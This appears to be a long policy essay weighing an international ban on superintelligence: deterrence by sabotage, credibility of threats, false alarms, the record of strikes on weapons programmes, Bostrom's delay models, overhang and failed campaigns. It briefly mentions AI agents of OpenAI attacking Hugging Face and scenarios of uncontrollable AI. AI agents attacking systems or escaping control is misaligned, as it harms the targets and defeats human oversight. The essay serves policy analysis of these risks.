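Some of those measures need no violence. The earlier draft from If Anyone Builds It suggests that the US and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's data centres. Factories could also make chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Either would be much safer than an airstrike, but neither would stop a project that used older, undeclared chips.

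### Deterrence without a ban

Some strategists think states will restrain one another by threats, with or without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state bids for dominance through superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether it keeps control of the system or loses it, so they will try to disable the project before it succeeds.

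States could begin by spying on a rival's AI project, then bribe or blackmail insiders to corrupt the training data, or quietly introduce faults that make the finished model perform poorly. If that failed, they could openly attack the cooling systems or nearby power plants with malware, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect its data centres by building them underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime. They say that states are already in this standoff, and deny that they are calling for attacks.

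This standoff resembles a ban in several ways. Nobody builds superintelligence while it lasts, states need to know what their rivals are doing, and the threat of force deters states from building it. Both plans also allow the halt to end. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states will eventually develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision.

A ban differs from the standoff mainly in that it sets a common rule. The MIRI draft would make training runs above a fixed size illegal and have inspectors from both superpowers check the data centres. In the standoff, each state decides for itself when a rival has gone too far, and may build whatever its rivals will tolerate. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that nobody knows where states' red lines on AI are, and that a gap in AI capability could lead to strikes on AI infrastructure. A published limit would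 make states less likely to cross a red line by accident.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the abilities it would forbid, and because "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". This is a good objection to a promise that nobody can check or enforce, but a weaker one to the MIRI draft, which includes both inspections and force. The objection does explain why the draft needs them.

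Deterrence by sabotage could also become riskier over time. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if developers learned to keep out hackers and spies, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. A ban would face the same problem, since its members would have the same tools for enforcing it.

### Why the threat has to be credible

A threat prevents cheating only if the cheat expects the others to act on it. Let g be what a state gains if its secret project succeeds, d what it loses if other states find and destroy the project, and k the chance that they do. Cheating doesn't pay if

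k > g / (g + d)

If the loss is as large as the gain, k has to be above 50% to deter cheating. Suppose inspectors find 90% of secret projects but governments act on only 40% of the discoveries. Then k is 36%, and the state cheats. Perfect inspection would raise k only to 40%, which is still too low, but acting on 60% of discoveries would raise it to 54%, which is enough.

Governments will hesitate most when the country breaking the ban has nuclear weapons, as the US, China, Britain and France all do. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the US or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. But Rendall et al. point out that the US risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.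 They think a state might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast, though by then there might be little time left to stop it.

In the running example, the decision to strike a secret project depends heavily on how dangerous a government thinks the project is. The risk of catastrophe is 30% under an evaded ban and 5% under an effective one, so destroying the project in time lowers the risk by 25 percentage points. Suppose that a strike on a nuclear power has a 40% chance of starting a great-power war, which we count as a quarter as bad as catastrophe. The expected harm from war is then equivalent to 10 points of catastrophe risk, less than the 25 points removed, so the strike is worth making. A government that thought the project added only 5 points of risk would not strike.

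The governments most likely to cheat on a ban are those that don't believe superintelligence is dangerous, and they may also find it hardest to believe that anyone would start a nuclear war over it. The coalition of great powers envisioned on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* could reduce that doubt by openly threatening force. This would probably deter a small country, but it would do less to deter the US or China, because a coalition against either one would be missing half of its strength.

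### False alarms

Governments would also have to decide whether an accusation was true. Suppose 5% of suspicious sites are real violations, and inspectors flag 90% of these but also wrongly flag 10% of the innocent sites. Out of 1,000 suspicious sites, they would flag 45 of the 50 violations and 95 of the 950 innocent sites. Only 45 of the 140 flagged sites, or about 32%, would be real violations.

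Only 32% of the alarms from a test that is 90% accurate are therefore real, because innocent sites are so much more common than violations. If only 1% of suspicious sites were violations, that share would fall to 8%. At the original rate of violations, counting only alarms confirmed by a second, independent check of equal accuracy would raise the share from 32% to 81%. In practice, both checks might well make the same mistake, for instance if they relied on the same informant.

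In the example above, a strike on a nuclear power loses 10 points and gains 25 if the project is real, so it is worth making only if the project is at least 40% likely to be real, which takes two alarms that agree. Against a weak country, the chance of a great-power war might be 4% instead of 40%. The strike would lose only 1 point, and a government that considered nothing else would attack if it thought the project was just 4% likely to be real. Attacks on such weak evidence would almost always be mistaken, and the calculation leaves out everyone the bombs would kill. The MIRI draft requires credible evidence but doesn't specify how likely a violation has to be. Setting a minimum probability would protect weak countries better.

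An inspection is the obvious way to settle doubts about whether a country is complying with the ban, but a government that refuses one isn't necessarily cheating. It may want to protect ordinary military secrets, or fear that an adversary will use the inspectors' report to choose targets.

### The record against weapons programmes

Governments have used sanctions, sabotage and force against nuclear and other weapons programmes for more than 40 years.

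| Date | Target | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Iraq | Israel bombs the Osirak reactor | Iraq loses the reactor and expands a secret programme |
| 1991–98 | Iraq | UN sanctions and inspections | Inspectors dismantle most of the weapons programmes |
| 1998 | Iraq | The US and Britain bomb suspected weapons sites | Inspectors stay out for four years |
| 2003 | Iraq | A US-led coalition invades | Searchers find no active nuclear programme and no stockpiles |
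| Since 2006 | North Korea | UN sanctions | The weapons programme continues |
| 2006–15 | Iran | UN sanctions | Iran accepts limits, which later collapse |
| 2010 | Iran | Stuxnet, a computer worm, wrecks centrifuges | Iran replaces them and goes on enriching uranium |
| 2025–26 | Iran | Israel and the US bomb nuclear sites | Heavy damage, but inspectors lose track of the uranium |

Osirak is the usual example of a successful strike, since the reactor never operated. But Iraq responded with a larger secret effort to enrich uranium, which continued until the 1991 Gulf War stopped it. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or brought it closer.

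The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how much harm a false alarm can do. The US and its allies said that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction. UN inspectors, who had returned a few months earlier, had found no sign that the nuclear programme had restarted, and American searchers later concluded that it had ended in 1991. The war killed more than 100,000 people. Sanctions and inspections had largely worked, but this was difficult to prove after four years without inspectors.

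North Korea's nuclear programme is the clearest failure of sanctions. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes treating states that break an AI ban as pariahs, as North Korea has been. It notes that much of the world complies with the measures against North Korea, though a number of countries violate them, and acknowledges that the penalties weren't enough to stop the programme. Nobody has bombed North Korea since it tested a weapon in 2006, which fits the view that threats of force work badly against nuclear powers, but its artillery could already reach Seoul and may also have deterred an attack. The US considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but let China build the bomb.

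Iran is the most recent case and probably the most relevant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which inspectors from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, have never seen. They had planned to visit it on the day the bombing began. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where the plant is, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*.

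Before the strikes, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency were at Iranian sites almost daily. Since then Iran has kept them out of the bombed sites, and they can't locate 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade and enough for up to ten bombs. The US and Israel attacked again in February 2026. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but talks on limiting the programme had not begun when Bloomberg published *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*).

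The strikes removed most of Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, and Gulf News' *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* found no verified evidence that Iran has used the gap in inspections to move towards a weapon, so it is too early to call them a failure. But inspectors could watch the programme before the strikes, and they can't watch what is left of it. Iran refuses to discuss inspections as long as the US threatens further attacks, and accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' authority as cover for bombing. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. The 2015 deal suggests that pressure can secure inspections when the target gets something in return, though events since 2025 suggest that an actual attack can end them.

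Strikes might set back an AI project for longer than a nuclear one, because Iran could build new centrifuges itself, whereas few countries could replace 100,000 advanced chips if the suppliers refused to sell. But a finished model is a file that its owner can copy to another site before an attack, and the researchers would keep what they had learned.

### The cost of war in the example

Even under an effective ban, a false alarm or a dispute over an inspection could start a war. Suppose the ban adds 4 percentage points to the chance of a great-power war, which we again count as a quarter as bad as catastrophe. This reduces the ban's gain from 15 points to 14. The attempt then raises the overall risk by 0.1 points instead of leaving it unchanged, and the break-even chance of an effective ban rises from 10% to just under 11%.

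The expected harm is larger if failed bans also make war more likely. A partial ban might be the most dangerous, because its members could try to force other states to stop. If partial and evaded bans add the same 4 points to the chance of war, attempting a ban raises the overall risk by 0.35 points.

Threats also prevent some cheating, which can offset the danger they create. If the added chance of war applies only when every capable state has joined the ban, the overall loss is 0.15 points. Threats make up for that loss if they cut the share of such bans that somebody evades from 33% to about 29%.

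All these figures count only the war risk that a ban would add, but there may be conflict without a ban too. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, states will sabotage one another's AI projects even without a treaty. Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories more likely to end in war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the US could reassure rivals who might otherwise start a preventive war for fear of an American lead in AI.

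Suppose the chance of a great-power war is 10% under an effective ban. If the chance would be 6% without a ban, the ban adds the 4 points assumed above. But if an unrestrained race would make it 12%, the ban lowers it by 2 points, a gain of half a point in the example, even though the ban's members might still bomb a data centre. Anyone who expects the race itself to lead to sabotage and strikes should therefore count the force a ban might need much less against it, and perhaps not at all.

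## The benefits a lasting ban gives up

The running example has so far included only the risk of catastrophe. By that measure, an effective ban that lasts forever is as good as one that ends after five years. But a ban also delays whatever good a safe superintelligence would do, and some people it could have saved will die in the meantime.

Bostrom tries to measure this loss in the 2026 paper where he warns against treating a world without superintelligence as safe. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and old age. Superintelligence might find cures for nearly all diseases and for ageing, so he compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

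### Launching now or never

The simplest model in the paper offers two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that everyone's yearly risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

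(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. If life also became twice as good, the limit would be 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom has told critics that he picked the 1,400 figure somewhat arbitrarily. He also says the model shows only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable.

The limit assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only 10% of people did and the rest still had 40 years left, the limit would fall to 77%, and if only 1% did, it would fall to 25%. The limit also depends on what medicine can achieve under a ban. MIRI's draft would allow AI for drug discovery, and if such tools raised life expectancy to 200 years, the limit would be 86%.

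One critic complained that Bostrom never estimates in the paper how likely a breakthrough against ageing is without superintelligence. Bostrom replied that progress on ageing has been slow, though weaker AI might speed it up. He does say in the paper that if the rate of age-related decline were about to drop by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most people alive today could expect to survive the wait.

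### When waiting is worthwhile

A launch can also come later, after safety research has made it less dangerous. In Bostrom's timing model, research cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying. If S is the share of today's population still alive at the launch, the average person can expect this many more years of life:

40 × (1 − S) + S × (1 − risk at launch) × 1,400

The model assumes that one person in 40 dies each year. Suppose a launch has a 20% risk of failure and research cuts that risk by 10% a year. Waiting at first lowers the risk by about 2.1 percentage points a year, but people who die in the meantime miss the benefits of a successful launch, a loss equivalent to about 2 points of added risk. Waiting is therefore slightly better at first. After eight months, the risk has fallen below 19%, and the deaths outweigh the gain because further research removes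 less risk.

The table gives the best delay for a range of cases from Bostrom's paper.

| Yearly cut in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

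(The paper prints 14.3 years in the top right cell, but a reader who reran the model found that the formula gives 31.4.)

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily. If safety improves fast, a short delay is enough, and if it hardly improves, waiting achieves little. When the risk is 99% and research makes no progress, the best choice is never to launch.

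The results are sensitive to how people value their future years. In the basic model, with a 50% risk and a 1% yearly improvement, launching at once is best. If people give each future year 3% less weight than the year before, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, launching at once is best again. If, in addition, each extra year of life matters somewhat less than the one before, the best delay is 4.4 years.

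The model also overstates the harm of short delays. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. That is less than 0.8% of the world's population, while Bostrom assumes 2.5%. People have an average of 40 years left to live, and most are young enough that they are fairly unlikely to die soon. If the death rate is set at 0.9%, to allow for today's population aging over the next decade, the best delay for a 20% risk and a 10% yearly improvement rises from eight months to nearly ten years.

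In a more elaborate version of the model, safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. The risk falls by 70% a year for the first few months, then by 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. If AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 50%, the best pause after it arrives lasts 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to reach AGI quickly and then slow down before fully deploying it.

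A ban on developing superintelligence would stop the work much earlier and so miss this period of rapid progress. But Bostrom's plan requires researchers to keep the finished system under control while they study it, and every developer to wait when cheating is most tempting. An early ban gives up some safety research in return for a better chance that the halt holds.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing towards superintelligence, a position he finds "abhorrent". Bostrom writes that the models don't imply any particular policy by themselves, but he does suggest moving quickly towards AGI as a possible practical conclusion, so the criticism isn't unfair.

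### Counting future generations

All these models count only people alive now, so they would assign no loss to a world where everyone became infertile tomorrow but lived out a happy life. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, gave this example in the discussion of Bostrom's paper and expected almost any politician to call it a catastrophe. He added that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to justify gambling humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality.

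Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the models leave out much of what living people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom answered that people also want their parents to live, which favours an earlier launch. He doesn't endorse the narrow view as a complete ethics, but thinks it deserves some weight alongside other views. He also argued that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations. That is true, but a government can give little weight to future people's welfare and still care a great deal whether future people exist at all.

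Another reader pointed out that the model gives a 97% chance of killing everyone the same score as killing 97% of people for certain. Most of us would find the second option monstrous, and if future generations matter, the first is even worse, because the survivors of the second could rebuild. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting a technology advance, even if the expected results are the same, and that some people would object to the second option's unequal outcome.

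Even a little concern for future people lengthens the delay. The reader who found the misprint assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a 20% risk and a 10% yearly improvement, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months and could still expect to live about 1,000 years. The assumption lengthened every delay in the basic model by at least four years.

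For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, the drawback of delaying superintelligence is longer exposure to other threats. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* argues that superintelligence could reduce most of these threats, including engineered diseases. Delay therefore lowers the total risk only if AI is dangerous compared with them.

Suppose the other threats carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and a safe superintelligence would end them. If the risk from AI starts at the same 20% and falls by 10% each year, the best delay is about 29 years, by which time that risk is just under 1%. If the other threats carry a 1% chance each year, the best delay is about eight years. These figures are invented, but they show why someone who worries about pandemics and nuclear war might want a shorter ban than someone who worries mainly about AI.

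In a 2003 paper, Bostrom calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* disputes the usual argument for delay, which is that the value of future generations vastly outweighs any loss to people alive today. That argument depends on what would follow a catastrophe, because if the AI systems that replaced us had good lives, a utilitarian would have to count those lives too. It also assumes that the delay ends, since a permanent ban would also deny future generations whatever superintelligence could do for them.

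### Bans that never end

In the 2023 debate about pausing AI, Matthew Barnett compared past moratoria to see whether a temporary halt would likely stay temporary. Some ended within a few years, and others became permanent or nearly permanent.

| Restricted activity | Start | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments with recombinant DNA | 1974 | Scientists agreed on safety rules in 1975 and resumed the work |
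| US funding for research that could make some viruses more dangerous | 2014 | Funding resumed in 2017, with a special review |
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | 1958 | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, but a treaty followed in 1963 |
| German nuclear power | 2011 | A three-month shutdown of older reactors led to a full phase-out by 2023 |
| Human cloning and heritable gene editing | Varies | Many countries still forbid them |

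Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. He thought an initially temporary ban would probably continue by default, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system isn't hiding its intentions. A government that demanded such proof might wait decades.

We can't infer from these cases how often moratoria become permanent, since Barnett chose them as examples, but they do suggest why some moratoria end and others last. The DNA researchers wanted to resume their work and could agree on laboratory precautions that would make it safe enough. Opposition to human cloning is largely moral, so better equipment wouldn't remove it. Superintelligence has features of both. Companies and armed forces would press hard to lift a ban, but there is no accepted test of safety, and some opponents would reject superintelligence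 even if it were safe.

Good enforcement could also make a ban harder to end. Bostrom notes that a tightly enforced worldwide ban leaves no country where development could continue. He also describes how a temporary halt could drag on without anyone deciding to make it permanent. Governments could keep putting off a launch, as a swimmer who dreads cold water can put off getting in every day. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group of leaders may prefer to leave the risk to the next.

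The conditions for lifting a ban therefore affect its value as much as its penalties do. The Statement on Superintelligence leaves open who would decide whether its two conditions are met, and the Sanders–Casar bill has no provision for lifting its ban on superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, although Bostrom thinks they would eventually want to build superintelligence, perhaps with the help of genetically enhanced researchers.

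A fixed end date would prevent a ban from becoming permanent by default, but the ban might end before the technology is safe. Basing the decision to lift the ban on evidence of safety is better if the evidence is good enough. In a version of Bostrom's model with safety tests, the best policy is to launch early when systems keep passing and wait longer when they fail. But a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time, so a few passes couldn't justify much confidence.

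The chance that a ban becomes permanent also depends on who must agree to end it. Suppose the US and China are each 60% likely to decide that superintelligence has become safe enough, and they judge independently. The ban then has a 36% chance of ending if both must agree, and an 84% chance if either can end it alone. Requiring both to agree gives more protection against a reckless government but makes a permanent ban more likely.

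### Overhang

AI capabilities may jump suddenly when a ban ends. If companies keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods while large training runs are illegal, they build up a stock of advances that no one is fully using. This is called an overhang. Once the ban ends, developers can use several years of advances at once.

Suppose a ten-year ban forbids large training runs but restricts nothing else. If the stock of chips doubles every year, the world ends up with about 1,000 times as much compute. If methods also improve threefold a year, each chip can do the work of about 59,000 chips at the start of the ban. Together, these would allow a 60-million-fold jump in effective compute when the ban ends. That figure is probably much too high, because researchers need large experiments to find some of the best methods, but even a far smaller jump would be abrupt.

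Steady progress lets developers find faults in one generation of models before they build the next, and gives governments and the public time to adapt. If a ban ended and capabilities jumped, safety methods that worked on the old models might fail on far more capable ones. The jump could also restart the race with the competitors closer together, because a country that was well behind when the ban began may have built up as many chips as the leader. In an extreme case that Bostrom describes, the ban holds until ordinary computers can run dangerous models, and nobody can control them any longer.

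The prospect of a jump might prevent the ban from ending. Barnett expected governments to foresee the jump and extend the ban, which would make the overhang larger.

Advocates reply that a successful ban would also stop compute growth and improvements in methods, which is true of some designs. If the ban in the example also stopped chip production and slowed improvements in methods to 30% a year, the jump after ten years would be about 14-fold. It might be smaller, because many old chips would have worn out. Developers would then have to wait for factories to make new ones, and governments could raise the production limit a little each year while they checked that the models remained safe.

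These limits would leave fewer chips to run the AI that the ban allows, so people could use less of it. The inference-only chips of the hardwired pause would avoid much of this loss, but not all of the overhang. Unless the chips could run only the models built into them, they could run millions of copies of a new model as soon as somebody trained it.

In the running example, an effective ban leaves a 5% risk of catastrophe, including the risk after the ban ends. If an overhang doubled this to 10%, the attempt would raise the overall risk by 0.5 percentage points, and the break-even chance of an effective ban would rise from 10% to about 14%.

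### The example in terms of value

To count the benefits of superintelligence, suppose a catastrophe is worth 0 and the immediate arrival of safe superintelligence is worth 100. The baseline, which has a 20% risk of catastrophe, is then worth 80.

The first column of values below counts only people now alive and uses Bostrom's life expectancies and death rate. The second counts mainly future generations, so a delay loses almost no value. The second column also assumes that a future without superintelligence would be half as good as one with it.

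| Outcome | People now alive | Mainly future generations |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, or no ban | 80 | 80 |
| Partial ban | 75 | 75 |
| Evaded ban | 70 | 70 |
| Effective ban that ends after 5 years | 84 | 95 |
| Effective ban that ends after 20 years | 59 | 95 |
| Effective ban that never ends | 3 | 48 |

For people now alive, an effective ban stops being the best outcome if it lasts more than about seven years. At the death rates people actually face, the limit is closer to 20 years. Whether a ban can end that soon depends on how fast safety research advances. Cutting the risk from 20% to 5% in five years would require reducing it by about 24% a year, while doing so in 20 years would require less than 7% a year.

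The danger for future generations is that the ban never ends. An effective ban is better than the baseline only if the chance that it is permanent is below about 32%. If that chance is 20%, an effective ban is worth 85.5 instead of 95, and the chance of getting one must be 23%, rather than 10%, for the attempt to break even. If the ban is certain to be permanent, it is better than the baseline only if a future without superintelligence is worth at least 84% as much as one with it. If such a future is worth less than that, the attempt isn't justified however likely it is to succeed, because success would be worse than not trying.

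A high baseline risk makes a long ban much easier to justify. If the risk is 95% without a ban and 30% with an effective one, having no ban is worth only 5. Even a permanent ban is then worth 35 to someone who gives most weight to future generations. For people now alive, a 20-year ban is worth 44, but a permanent one is worth only about 3. The permanent ban is worth less to them than no ban because 95% is below the 97% limit in Bostrom's first model.

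## Failed campaigns and bans that take effect in stages

A campaign that spends years telling governments and voters that superintelligence could kill everyone will probably have some effect even if it fails. The running example assumes no such effect, so the risk of catastrophe stays at 20% in the 65% of cases where the attempt produces no ban.

If a failed campaign raises the risk by 0.5 percentage points, and the probability of failure is 65%, the attempt adds about 0.3 points to the total risk instead of breaking even. The chance of an effective ban needed to break even then rises from 10% to 12%. If failure instead lowers the risk by 0.5 points, the attempt lowers the total by about 0.3 points, and the chance needed falls to 8%.

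The less likely a ban is, the more the effect of failed attempts matters. Suppose an attempt has a 2% chance of producing an effective ban, a 4% chance of a partial one and a 1% chance of an evaded one. The effects of those three outcomes still cancel out, but the other 93% of attempts produce no ban. If each of these failures has an effect of 0.5 points, the total changes by almost 0.5 points, while the 2% chance of an effective ban lowers it by only 0.3 points.

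A failed campaign would change the risk by that amount if it shifted the careful developers' chance of finishing first by only 2.5 percentage points, or the chance of an effective ban later on by just over three.

### What a lost campaign leaves behind

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a push for one, could backfire. Most of them require somebody to stop work, but five need only a campaign:

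- Governments respond with badly designed rules that add paperwork and do nothing about the real danger.
- Nobody heeds the warnings, no catastrophe follows, and the people who gave them lose credibility.
- The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic importance, and countries compete harder.
- Some supporters turn to extremism or violence, and attitudes become too polarised for careful policy.
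- AI companies and their allies organise against the campaign and push safety researchers aside.

Bostrom also mentions possible gains. Safety research might get more money because it is a more acceptable alternative to a pause, and the world might prepare more seriously for advanced AI. Bostrom calls the ways of backfiring "many and quite plausible" but doesn't estimate the size of any harm or gain, so we can't tell from the list whether failure is bad on balance.

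Loss of credibility is a real danger because even accurate warnings usually look wrong afterwards. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, there is an 80% chance that none will happen. Naming a date increases the danger. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of a Foreign Affairs article, mentions researchers who argue that disaster could come as early as 2027. If that year passes without one, opponents will quote them, even though they only said that a disaster was possible by then.

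It is harder to blame campaigners for the opposition. ControlAI points out that AI companies already spend hundreds of millions of dollars on lobbying, and expects them to spend more as they approach superintelligence, whatever campaigners do. Proposals much milder than a ban also provoke opposition. When the heads of the leading laboratories called for slower development in September, the head of the Canadian company Cohere accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel", and Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the warnings irresponsible, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*.

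A defeat can also lead to a weaker law. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes and keep the ability to shut their models down. A year later the senator who introduced it got SB 53 passed and signed, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither bill was a ban, but a failed campaign for a ban might lead to similar compromises.

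Such compromises aren't always useful. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, worry that a political backlash against AI could produce poorly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. The US government's voluntary security review of new models, which began in August, might become a serious check or a formality. Its parameters were still unclear in September (NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026)).

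Other gains are easy to overlook because they don't appear in any law. ControlAI's only employee in Canada briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, and the group says this led to several parliamentary hearings on the risks of AI. Lawmakers who have attended hearings would need less persuading after a serious accident, though the hearings themselves don't make AI safer.

### Whether warnings helped to start the race

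Critics of ControlAI's plan say that warnings about AI have already backfired once, by leading to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic. There is good evidence for part of this claim. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be better if someone other than Google got there first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, partly because of disagreements about safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021.

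ControlAI replies that Altman and Amodei did what people in their jobs normally do. Altman was an entrepreneur and started a company, while Amodei was an AI researcher and did AI research. ControlAI adds that democratic governments spread decisions among many people, which should favour caution if those people understand the risk of extinction. The critics answer that politicians' job is to gain power, so politicians will want AI for military and social control.

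Warning a government about superintelligence could prompt it to build one. In 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the US went on to build one first. But the owner of an atomic bomb could control it, and a government that expected to lose control of superintelligence would have less reason to build it. The warning could still backfire if politicians believed that superintelligence is powerful but dismissed the claim that nobody can control it.

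Altman's email also suggests that he wanted to build AI partly because a halt seemed impossible, and not only out of fear. So a campaign that spreads fear without making a ban look achievable could encourage more people to race.

Further warnings would probably do less harm now than in 2015, because the companies already exist and both superpowers already regard AI as strategically important. Trump, for example, concluded that "whoever wins AI wins" without needing campaigners to persuade him.

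### The pause letter of 2023

The best-known failed campaign is the open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 (then OpenAI's newest model) for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, ways to mark AI-generated content, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. More than 30,000 people signed it.

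No leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he didn't present this as a response to the letter, which he thought lacked technical nuance. Google said in May that it was training its next major model, Gemini. Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI in July. The letter can't have caused him to start the company, since he had registered it two weeks before the letter appeared.

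Governments didn't impose a moratorium either, but they did some of the other things the letter asked for:

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | Britain announces £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which later becomes its AI Security Institute |
| July 2023 | Seven American companies promise the White House that they will test their models and develop ways to mark AI-generated content |
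| October 2023 | President Biden orders developers to report their largest training runs |
| November 2023 | Twenty-eight countries sign a declaration on AI risk at a summit in Britain |

The letter's clearest effect was on the European Parliament. In April, twelve members who were working on the EU's AI Act cited it in an open letter calling for a world summit on AI. Its influence on the other measures is much harder to judge, because politicians would probably have done something about AI in 2023 without it. The EU had proposed its AI Act in 2021. ChatGPT had come out four months before the letter, and GPT-4 eight days before. In May, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers, and the heads of the leading laboratories signed a separate statement on the risk of extinction.

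Some of the gains didn't last. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". This looks like the loss of credibility that Bostrom describes, but a change of government and the commercial success of AI could explain it just as well.

The loss of credibility wasn't permanent either, and events seem to have changed more minds than open letters did. In 2026 Altman and Amodei, who hadn't signed the letter, called for slower development. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic set off the September debate, thought "warning shots" such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had made agreements between American laboratories more viable (WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026)).

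The 2023 letter is therefore weak evidence that a failed campaign does little lasting harm and may do some good. We can't tell from it whether the effect on risk was as large as 0.5 points, or even whether risk rose or fell. The letter also called for only a six-month pause. A long campaign for criminal penalties and a permanent ban would threaten the companies far more and could provoke a stronger reaction.

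### Bans that wait for other countries

Campaigners can reduce the harm of a partly successful attempt by writing a treaty whose duties begin only when certain states have joined. Until then, no developer has to stop, so careful developers don't fall behind careless ones.

In the running example, such a rule turns every partial ban into no ban. If nothing else changes, the attempt lowers the risk by 1 point. But the rule might also halve the chances of both an effective ban and an evaded one, because one reluctant government could now block the treaty. The attempt would then lower the risk by 0.5 points, and if a failed campaign also adds 0.5 points of risk, that reduction almost disappears.

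Past treaties have used very different conditions.

| Treaty | Condition for taking effect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The US, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states ratify | In force after two years, but China and France stay out until 1992 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | At least 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption ratify | In force after about 15 months, and every UN member eventually joins |
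| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Any 65 states ratify | In force after four years |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | All 44 named states ratify | Not in force after 30 years |

The test-ban treaty's list covers the 44 states that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors. It was meant to make sure that the treaty bound India, Pakistan and Israel along with the established nuclear powers. India said before the treaty opened for signature that it wouldn't sign. Today nine of the 44 ratifications are missing, including Russia's, which it withdrew in 2023.

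A treaty that takes effect only if every state on a long list ratifies it can easily fail, even when each state is likely to ratify. If each of 44 states has an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them do is only 10%. At 99% each, it is 64%. With only two states at 95% each, it is 90%.

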